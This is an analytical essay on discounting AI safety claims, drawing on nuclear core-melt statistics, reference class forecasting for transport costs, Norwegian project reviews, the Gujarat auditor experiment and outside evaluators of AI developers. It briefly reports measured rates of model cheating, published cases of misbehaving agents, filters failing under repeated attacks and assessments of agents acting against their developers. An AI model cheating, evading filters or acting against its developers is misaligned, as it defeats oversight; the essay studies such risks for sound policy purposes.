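Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011: one at Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They treat the three reactors that melted at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami caused all three. The resulting rate is about one in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

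Other sources count reactor accidents differently. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents and leaves out Dumfries. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a reactor core, many of them at experimental reactors. It argues that today's risk is much lower because most of the ten happened early on.

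| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 18,500 | 1 in 6,200 | 3 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 5 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 | 8 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 11 |

All four rates are higher than Rasmussen's estimate, but his team was writing about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. By the end of 2011, American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years and had one of the four melts Rose and Sweeting counted. If the true risk were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, as Rasmussen estimated, there would still be a 17 per cent chance of at least one melt in that time. So even 36 years after the estimate, the American record can't rule it out. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*,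 Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) find the gap between calculated and actual accidents around the world worrying, but warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events.

The NRC became more cautious about very small numbers, and in a later study of five plants it advised readers to be wary of any core-damage estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

### What can be measured instead

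Delivery is the easiest factor in the safety-benefit formula to check. An inspector can find out whether a developer switched on a filter or gave a safety team the computing power it had promised. But delivering a measure reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the measure works, which other evidence has to show, and if it is still in place when the danger arrives.

Evaluators can also measure how often a safeguard or a model fails in tests. Measuring a failure rate near one in 100,000 directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needed only about 1,000 runs with checked results, plus a less resource-intensive scan. The method involves altering a model so that it fails more often, measuring that higher rate and using it to estimate the original one. It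 depends on failures becoming rarer in a predictable way as the alteration is undone.

The OpenAI study of deployments is the closest equivalent to checking a passenger forecast. To forecast how often a newer model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in real conversations with an older model and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. Across the models they studied, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of a type of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better where rates changed a lot.

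Test results on fairly common kinds of misbehaviour are evidence about catastrophe only if the tests resemble the dangerous situation, the model behaves the same way in both, and the score reflects the safeguard and not just general capability, which raises scores on some safety benchmarks. Attackers also keep trying. If a filter fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

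Near misses are more common than disasters, and even one can help estimate how often a safety system will fail. After a German reactor's emergency shutdown system failed a routine test, NRC staff divided that one failure by 659 reactor-years of experience. From this, Lewis and colleagues estimated that the system would fail about six times in every 100,000 emergencies, four to five times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study.

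That calculation was possible because the staff knew how long reactors had been running and could assume that operators would report such a failure. Reporting is often less consistent. Rose and Sweeting found 54 known accidents at American reactors, when about 15 would be expected at the rate in other countries, and they could not tell whether the United States had more accidents or just better records. OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents are even harder to interpret because the company selected them. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from near misses, evaluators need consistent reporting, a count of how often things could have gone wrong, and reason to think that near misses and disasters have the same causes.

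Frequent, smaller harms are the easiest to measure well. Suppose 1 per cent of users suffer some harm in a year, and a safeguard would halve that rate. A developer who gave the safeguard to 3,700 users and withheld it from another 3,700 would have a good chance of detecting the effect within a year. A popular chatbot has far more users than this test requires.

A fall in small harms doesn't guarantee a similar fall in large ones. After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent, yet Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in how likely an incident was to become extremely costly once it had started. Wheatley and colleagues studied a larger set of accidents and found that after Three Mile Island the cost of a typical accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, while extreme losses made up more of the total. Better reporting of small accidents may explain some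 of that change. Fukushima accounted for about 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents in their data. An AI developer that reduced everyday incidents by 70 per cent could claim the same reduction in catastrophic risk only if the safeguard also worked against the causes of catastrophes.

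## Can past results be used to correct new safety claims?

Officials who can't check a forecast directly can look up how similar forecasts turned out. Reference class forecasting uses those results to calculate a correction. It grew out of research by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky, and planners of public works have used it since 2004, mainly to correct cost estimates. For AI safety, it would reduce a claimed benefit by as much as earlier claims turned out to be overstated.

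### The three steps

Flyvbjerg describes the method as follows:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects. It should be large enough for statistics to mean something, but the projects must be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Work out the distribution of results in that class, such as how far costs exceeded their estimates.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution and adjust its forecast.

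Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

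For British rail projects, the 2004 reference class implied that half would overrun by more than 40 per cent and a tenth by more than 68 per cent. Suppose planners estimate that a new line will cost £4 billion. A government that accepts a 50 per cent risk of overrun should add £1.6 billion to that estimate, and one that accepts only a 10 per cent risk should add £2.7 billion.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use, on the proposed Edinburgh Tram Line 2. The correction raised the planners' estimate from £320 million to £400 million for a 20 per cent risk of overrun, or to £357 million for a 50 per cent risk. The £357 million includes an uplift of 40 per cent, but it is less than 40 per cent above the planners' estimate because that estimate already included a contingency. Dividing £357 million by 1.4 gives a base estimate, without the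 contingency, of about £255 million.

### Has it made forecasts more accurate?

The UK government began requiring corrections for optimism in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large British transport projects approved after that date with a review of 50 earlier public projects. The average cost overrun was 38 per cent in the earlier projects and 5 per cent in the later ones. Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners had not used such corrections. British budgets were supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and 62 per cent of projects stayed within them. American budgets were supposed to have a 70 per cent chance, but only 53 per cent of projects stayed within them.

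The method probably explains only part of the improvement. The later British group includes only completed transport projects, so it leaves out cancelled and unfinished ones. Park also measured overruns against budgets that included contingency. A bigger contingency reduces the measured overrun even if the project costs the same, and managers may spend the extra money because it is available.

Individual forecasts also remained poor. British results ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over, and varied more than the American ones. The corrections seem to have removed most of the average error without helping planners predict which projects would go wrong. Still, the Department for Transport found in a note on British rail work that costs rose by only 7 per cent on average once uplifts and contingencies were included.

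Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method can correct for deliberate misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political pressure was the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce both kinds of bias, provided an independent agency did the checking. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman, but the study could not show which forecasts had been slanted on purpose. It also covers only costs, because the transport department had not applied the method to benefits.

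Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the method does not make cost estimates more accurate.

In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised the British uplifts in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. It also reviewed studies of the accuracy of reference class forecasting, the method behind the uplifts. In one study of 56 construction projects, the method was more accurate than two standard techniques. In another, of 420 Turkish buildings, it gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but other methods did better afterwards. For Saudi infrastructure, a model based on the causes of past overruns was more accurate.

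A correction can depend heavily on the sample. In the 2020 figures, the rail class grew from 46 projects to 355, and the median overrun fell from 40 per cent to 19 per cent. The £4 billion railway would now need only £760 million extra to reduce its risk of overrun to 50 per cent. The uplift for a 20 per cent risk, however, was 60 per cent, close to the 57 per cent that the Edinburgh forecast implied.

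The consultancy also gave benefit figures for 211 IT projects. The median project delivered what its promoters had promised, but the worst fifth fell short by at least 85 per cent. The average is unclear because one table shows benefits 21 per cent above forecast and another shows them 21 per cent below. If the second table is correct, an official who used the first would raise claims that should be lowered.

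De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, found the consultancy's analysis rigorous on the whole. But they wanted the method's predictions to be compared with actual costs since 2004, and the method to be tested on projects not used to calculate the corrections. They couldn't repeat the analysis because the data were confidential.

The transport department used reference class forecasting to set the contingency for HS2, a high-speed railway from London to Birmingham. Yet the National Audit Office (2026) reports that the expected cost has doubled since 2020, to between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion, because of underestimation, inefficient delivery and changes to the project. Mark Wild, who runs the company building the line, told a House of Commons committee that the estimates had been too optimistic and that the tools for dealing with optimism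 bias had failed to detect the problem.

Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, blames the base estimate. He says immature designs and long lists of exclusions had made it too low for any percentage uplift to fix. He heads Oxford Global Projects, which supplied the HS2 analysis, so he has a reason to blame the figure his firm was given. He accepts that Stewart's official review, *Major Transport Governance and Assurance Review*, fairly criticised the uplifts as too low. But Stewart also reports that the design was only about 4 per cent mature when the government took the railway to Parliament in 2013, which supports Budzier's point about immature designs.

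AI safety claims can have the same fault. If a developer tests a filter only against easy attacks, the average correction from past claims will be too small for its claim about that filter.

### What the 2026 Green Book requires

The UK government now tells officials to correct for optimism bias at the start of every appraisal, by raising estimates of costs and timescales and lowering estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their own organisation's average errors on similar proposals, or on those of similar bodies. If they later find ways to prevent specific risks, they can reduce the correction in proportion. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires uplifts based on statistics from similar projects.

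An organisation without a record of its own can adjust its estimates using generic percentages, but those in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) apply to costs and time, not benefits. Guidance for local partnerships gives an example of adjusting benefits. Officials proposing an AI safety programme would still have to find a suitable figure themselves.

The Green Book also warns that the usual ways of expressing uncertainty often miss rare outcomes with extreme costs. Many AI safety measures are meant to prevent such outcomes.

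### Reference classes for AI safety

Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 cases too few for proper reference class forecasting. The table assesses four sources of past cases.

| Past cases | Sample size | Similarity to new claims | Possible record keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 16 companies in the White House study | Useful for whether a company will keep a promise, not for how much harm it will prevent | Outside researchers, or the government that obtained the promises |
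| Research with dated goals | Few goals have fallen due | Good for similar research with specific goals | Funders |
| Safeguards re-tested by outsiders | Small and scattered, but able to grow within months | Best for new safeguards against the same kind of misuse | Government institutes and independent testers |
| Past safety regulations | 39 benefit forecasts in OMB's comparison | Fair for new laws, poor for technical safeguards | Auditors or officials who review regulations |

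The 480 scores in the White House study are not independent, because a company that keeps one promise is probably more likely to keep the next. The average score of 53 per cent is a more cautious starting point than 100 per cent for estimating the probability that a promise will be kept. It is only a rough one, because the scores measure public evidence that companies kept their promises rather than whether they kept them.

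Research goals will take longer to check. OpenAI's four-year plan for controlling superintelligent AI and Anthropic's interpretability goal both run until 2027. The AI Security Institute could build a better reference class from the about 60 studies in its Alignment Project if each team wrote down at the start what it expected to achieve and by when. The institute would also have to record failures, which researchers are less likely to publish than successes.

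Re-tests of safeguards are the most promising source of past results for correcting new claims. If a developer says that a filter blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, outsiders can run a comparable test within weeks. But testers may be keener to publish when they get past a safeguard, which would make safeguards seem less effective than they are. The record keeper should therefore log every re-test, or choose at random which safeguards to re-test. Even then, the record could be used to correct only claims about how safeguards perform in tests.

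When OpenAI's researchers forecast how often their models would misbehave, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption is a crude reference class forecast based on only one past model. Developers could build a larger reference class for safeguards by publishing in advance how many harmful answers they expect each safeguard to prevent.

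The regulations provide enough cases, but OMB's summary only classes each forecast as too high, accurate or too low, and a correction needs the ratio of actual to forecast benefit for each rule. The workplace safety agency overestimated benefits more often than the road safety agency, which suggests that each agency needs its own correction. But neither agency has 20 rules whose forecasts have been checked, and a new AI regulator would have none.

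### A worked correction

Suppose testers have compared claims with results for 20 safeguards. They divide the measured effect by the claimed effect and get ratios of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, each of them twice. The median is 0.6, and a fifth of the safeguards achieved 0.2 or less. The correction for a new claim is:

**Corrected risk reduction = claimed risk reduction × past ratio**

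A developer now claims that a safeguard will cut a risk by 50 per cent. Correcting the claim with the median past result lowers the figure to 30 per cent, and a cautious decision-maker who uses the 20th percentile gets 10 per cent. If the baseline risk is 2 per cent, the claimed reduction of 1 percentage point becomes 0.6 points on the median figure, or 0.2 on the cautious one. If the safeguard must cut the risk by at least 0.4 points to justify its cost, it passes on the median figure but fails on the cautious one.

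De Reyck and colleagues recommend the mean for economic appraisal, because a portfolio's total result depends on its extreme cases as well as its typical ones. The mean here is 0.56, which gives a reduction of 28 per cent. The choice between mean and median can matter much more than it does here. For rail costs in the 2020 update, the median overrun was 19 per cent and the mean was 30 per cent.

Twenty cases also leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard rank-based calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 0.8 for the median ratio and 0 to 0.5 for the 20th percentile. The corrected reduction could therefore range from 15 to 40 per cent, and the cautious one from 0 to 25 per cent.

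The decision-maker also has to know what the ratios include. If they include zeros for safeguards that developers promised but never switched on, the correction already allows for failed delivery. Multiplying by a separate probability of delivery would count those failures twice.

### Would a correction change decisions?

Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same correction to every proposal does not change their ranking. If each claim is cut by 40 per cent, claims of 50, 40 and 30 per cent become 30, 24 and 18 per cent, and a funder who always chooses the highest will choose the same proposal. They accept that a uniform correction still helps governments predict the cost of their whole programme.

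Correcting claims improves the choice between proposals if the correction differs between groups with known biases. Suppose that measures tested by their developers have achieved 0.4 of the claimed effect in the past, and independently tested measures have achieved 0.8. The correction then reduces a developer's claim of 50 per cent to 20 per cent and an independently tested claim of 40 per cent to 32 per cent, so the independently tested measure ranks higher.

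Even a uniform correction can change a decision about a single measure. If an official requires a model's safeguards to reduce risk by at least 40 per cent before its release, a claimed reduction of 50 per cent would meet that requirement, but would fall short if corrected to 30 per cent.

Stricter selection tends to produce larger overestimates, so a correction calculated when funders accepted half of all proposals may be too small when they accept a tenth.

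### Could promoters cancel it out?

Park notes the worry that planners will make their forecasts more optimistic once they know officials will adjust them. In the invented example, a developer who wants credit for a 50 per cent reduction could claim 83 per cent. If the safeguard achieves 30 per cent, the ratio of achieved to claimed reduction is only 0.36. Once enough developers do this, the standard correction becomes harsher, and honest developers lose credit for benefits they deliver.

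Unlike passenger forecasts, safety claims have a limit to this inflation, because no safeguard can remove more than 100 per cent of a risk. With a ratio of 0.36, a claim to remove the whole risk would be corrected to a 36 per cent reduction.

British experience suggests that promoters don't cancel out the whole correction. If they had, Park should have found overruns close to the old 38 per cent. HS2's low base estimate shows that a correction can still fail on a very large project, whether or not anyone intends it to. If each developer had its own ratio, those that exaggerated would have their later claims corrected more heavily, much as the Green Book uses an organisation's own errors. But few developers will have made 20 comparable claims.

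### Is AI too new, or each case too different?

Past results can be used to predict the errors in people's claims, and those errors can persist even as the technology changes. Rail forecasts, for example, stayed inaccurate for decades although planners had better models and data. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technology, and that past results may fail to predict unprecedented extreme outcomes.

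The errors in AI safety claims may be less stable, because models and attack methods change quickly. Record keepers can check this by using older cases to predict newer ones, as De Reyck and colleagues wanted for transport. If the first 20 safeguards had a median ratio of 0.6 and the next ten had 0.3, decision-makers should stop relying on the older figure. This check isn't possible for catastrophes that have never happened, so applying a correction based on everyday misuse to them would be a guess.

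Promoters can also always find something that makes their project unique. When asked whether his team was better than the earlier ones, Kahneman's curriculum expert said it was slightly below average, and his colleagues still ignored the record. The 2020 transport update handled such differences statistically. Traffic on British roads fell short of forecast by 1 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for roads in the full international sample. The data included 219 British roads, which was enough to give them their own class. British railways also looked better than average, with a shortfall of 10 per cent against 25, but the data included only 14 of them, so the consultancy recommended using the international figure until more results came in.

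An AI developer with one or two good results is in the same position as those railways. Its own evidence should still count. According to the update, the best forecasts combine the record of similar projects with evidence about the project itself. Suppose independent tests suggest that a new safeguard will deliver 0.9 of its claimed effect, while the median for past safeguards is 0.6. A decider who gives the two figures equal weight would use 0.75, so the claimed 50 per cent reduction becomes 37.5 per cent. As the developer's independent results accumulate, they should get more weight.

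## Which forms of independent review would work for AI?

A correction based on past results works best when forecasters want to be accurate. For promoters who would rather have an inflated figure, Flyvbjerg proposes checks that other people carry out:

- A neutral body, such as the treasury, appraises the project instead of the promoter.
- Independent experts review the forecasts. Where a lot of public money is involved, he suggests the national audit office.
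- The government publishes forecasts and reviews as soon as they exist, so that journalists and the public can examine them.
- The government reconsiders projects with inflated benefit-cost ratios, and stops those that the corrected figures don't justify.

The development banks that Parra López studied, whose forecasts showed little bias, use something close to the first check. Britain does not, because the department that wants the money writes the business case.

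Governments could apply this check unchanged to their own AI safety programmes by having treasury economists estimate the benefits. The check would need changes for AI developers, because a neutral body can't appraise a safeguard without access to the model and the unpublished test results.

### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway has used the second check on a large scale. After a run of scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s, a government working group found that eight of 11 large projects had gone over budget. Since 2000, outside consultants have had to check the cost estimates of most large state projects before parliament votes on their funding.

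The current rules are in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025). A ministry first describes the problem and compares at least two different solutions with doing nothing. Outside reviewers check this study before the cabinet chooses a solution (QA1). Planners then work out the details, and reviewers check the plan and its cost before parliament decides (QA2). The rules apply to projects above 1 billion kroner (roughly £75 million), or 300 million for digital projects. State oil investments and some state companies are exempt.

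The reviewers carry out a separate cost-benefit analysis at QA1 and make their own estimate of the uncertainty in the total cost at QA2, according to *The quality assurance scheme* from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). A QA2 review takes two to five months.

In Norway, the finance ministry assigned the reviews and the ministry responsible for the project paid for them, under the government's contract terms in *Bilag til Rammeavtale om kvalitetssikring av konseptvalgutredninger og forprosjekt* (2019). Five to seven groups of firms shared the work in fixed proportions, from 19 per cent for the group with the best bid to 10 per cent for the seventh. A group therefore had little to gain by pleasing the ministry whose project it was reviewing, though ministries did rate its work on a form. NTNU now says the responsible ministry places the orders in cooperation with the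 finance ministry. This change may give promoters more influence.

*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it began. On average, the earlier projects cost 13 per cent more than their budgets and the later ones 11 per cent less. The share that went over budget fell from 72 to 27 per cent. But the estimates were no more accurate, because the road authorities had gone from underestimating costs to overestimating them. The outside reviewers' estimates were more accurate than the authorities' own.

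These budgets were meant to have an 85 per cent chance of being enough, so about 15 per cent of projects should have exceeded them. In fact, 27 per cent did, but the sample is too small to say much about the difference. Part of the improvement may come from larger contingencies.

The scheme may not have caused all of the rest of the improvement. Small road projects, which needed no review, overran by 11 per cent on average both before and after 2000. But Odeck and colleagues found that overruns also seemed to shrink on some larger roads that were still below the threshold for review. Planners may have applied what they learned from the reviews to other projects, or something else may have improved the estimates for both the reviewed projects and these larger roads.

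More recent results cover other kinds of project. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reports that 74 per cent of 94 reviewed projects finished within budget and that the average project cost 4.8 per cent less than its budget. The other 26 per cent went over budget, compared with the 15 per cent expected if estimates were accurate and budgets were set at the 85 per cent level. Parliament usually sets budgets slightly below that level, which explains part of the difference, but the estimates were probably still a little optimistic. The finance ministry funds Klakegg's research programme, though the programme also publishes unflattering figures.

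Almost all of these results are about costs. About five years after projects open, the programme also judges whether they achieved their purpose, but by 2023 it had published such results for only 29 projects. Norway's experience is therefore weak evidence that outside review makes forecasts of benefits more accurate.

Norway's scheme would need changes to work for AI safety programmes. Reviewers can compare a road's cost with the costs of hundreds of other roads, but nobody has a similar record for reductions in risk. QA1 would probably be more useful than QA2, because its reviewers examine how serious the problem is and what would happen if the government did nothing. Those questions are the most likely to expose an inflated baseline risk. The threshold would also have to be lower. Britain's £100 million AI taskforce would have been large enough to qualify for review, but the £59 million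 Safeguarded AI programme and the £27 million Alignment Project would not have been.

### Publishing the promise

Britain's 2025 rule on publishing business cases is weaker than what Flyvbjerg proposes. Departments can delay publication until after Treasury approval, when the government has already committed itself, and they can publish a summary that leaves out the most important assumptions.

Late publication still has some value because it puts the promise on record, so officials can't quietly revise it. But the rule is too new for anyone to know whether it makes forecasts more accurate. Most projects approved since 2025 are years from producing benefits to compare with their forecasts.

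Earlier or fuller publication has already helped critics find possible errors in California's cybercrime forecast and the Center for AI Safety's research models. A summary would have given them much less to check.

Governments can therefore copy this check for their AI safety programmes without changes, preferably publishing before the decision. Developers would need an exception for dangerous details, such as the questions in a biological weapons test. Before testing, they could still publish the score that would lead them to add safeguards. If even the score is too sensitive, they could give it to a regulator, who would later check whether they had kept to it.

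### Stopping inflated projects

Norway's reviewers only make recommendations, which the government and parliament can ignore. The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has a little more power in practice, since its negative opinion on the AI Act's impact assessment led the European Commission to rewrite it.

Stopping a safety measure because its promoters exaggerated its benefits could do harm. Air bags, for example, were worth having even though the forecast of their benefits was inflated. Flyvbjerg's rule accounts for this by stopping only projects that fail on the corrected figures. Funders can apply the rule unchanged to AI safety research and public programmes by making later payments depend on a fresh estimate.

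A reviewer who blocked the release of an AI model would be stopping the product rather than the safety measure. That power requires a law, or an arrangement like the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. A bad report that could block a release would also do the developer more harm, so an auditor who depends on the developer for work would be reluctant to write one. The power to stop a model should therefore come with auditors whom the developer can't replace.

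### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

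Before the experiment, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

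1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

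The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors that they might. In 29 per cent of cases, the auditor had falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, which brought the rate down to about 6 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

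Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old one. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant in the new system would be cleaner than about 58 per cent of the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

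The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. For example, higher fees alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and re-checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. They also have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

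This is the strongest evidence available that changing who chooses and pays auditors makes their reports more honest. It comes from one industry in one state, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later and the regulator punished serious violations. The method can work for AI tests of fairly common kinds of misbehaviour, because a second team can rerun them on the same model. Re-checking a claim about preventing rare catastrophes would only repeat the same judgement, so the method would not work there.

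Because there are few leading developers, a larger share of audits would also need re-checking. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them re-checked, but an auditor who covers only one AI model and falsifies that single report has only a 20 per cent chance. A government would probably have to re-check every important audit.

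Random assignment would be harder too, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and developers will worry about an auditor who also works for their rivals. Giving a handful of approved groups fixed shares of the work, as Norway does, may be a more practical way to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. A levy on developers could pay for the audits.

### Why paying for catches can fail

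*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game theory model to examine a possibly simpler alternative for AI, paying auditors for each violation they find. In the model, the government requires AI companies to hire private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see that choice before deciding whether to work safely.

In their main example, good tests cost a regulator 1 more than poor ones, and the government's payment is 1.2. Regulators with poor tests never catch anyone. If companies work safely only when they face good tests, regulators earn:

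| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Paid only for catching unsafe companies | Paid unless it misses an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | Work safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor tests | Cut corners | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a regulator is paid only when it catches unsafe conduct. Good tests deter companies from acting unsafely, so the regulator catches nobody and cannot recover the cost of the tests. A larger reward would not help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Regulators therefore choose poor tests, and companies act unsafely. If the government instead pays a regulator unless it misses unsafe conduct, good tests are worth buying as long as the payment exceeds their extra cost.

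That second scheme assumes that the government finds out about every miss. Suppose it finds out only with probability *v*. If the payment is *g* and the extra cost of good tests is 1, a regulator with good tests earns *g* − 1, and one with poor tests earns *g*(1 − *v*) on average. Good tests are more profitable only if *g* is greater than 1/*v*. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost of good tests.

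The re-checks in Gujarat solved this problem by making it easier to discover what auditors had missed, and auditors there earned more for accuracy, not for the number of violations they reported. Bova and colleagues similarly say that the government would have to keep monitoring AI companies itself. Their model has not been tested in practice and is best read as a warning against one tempting way of paying auditors.

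### Who reviews AI developers now?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit METR access to its systems similar to what its employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. More such reviews are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that developers signed in September. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

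This table compares these arrangements with those in Gujarat and Norway.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who can censor the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant's emissions | Not the plant. The auditor reports to the regulator. |
| Norway, under the 2019 contract | The finance ministry, mostly by fixed shares | The ministry responsible for the project | The plans and cost estimates | The two ministries, though reports are normally public |
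| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR relies on donations | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | Presumably the company | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

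METR sees far more than the auditors in Gujarat did, but developers still choose their reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has long said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Even so, an evaluator that needs access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer that grants it.

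The consultancy Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also partners with Anthropic to sell AI to businesses. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would lose something if customers stopped trusting Anthropic's models.

Access has already led to useful criticism. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report in line with the review.

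Redactions can still prevent anyone else from checking the reviewer's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR could at least say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

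Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since information about the speed of a company's research is more valuable to its rivals than information about this risk.

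A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could read the unredacted version and say publicly whether anything redacted contradicts the conclusions. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, but her point about repeatable tests fits the evidence from Gujarat.

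The auditors due under the accord have the weakest position so far. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will face the same conflict of interest as auditors did under Gujarat's old system. They may also have to start before they know what to audit, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The government could fix much of this by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a common fund.

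### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

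The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

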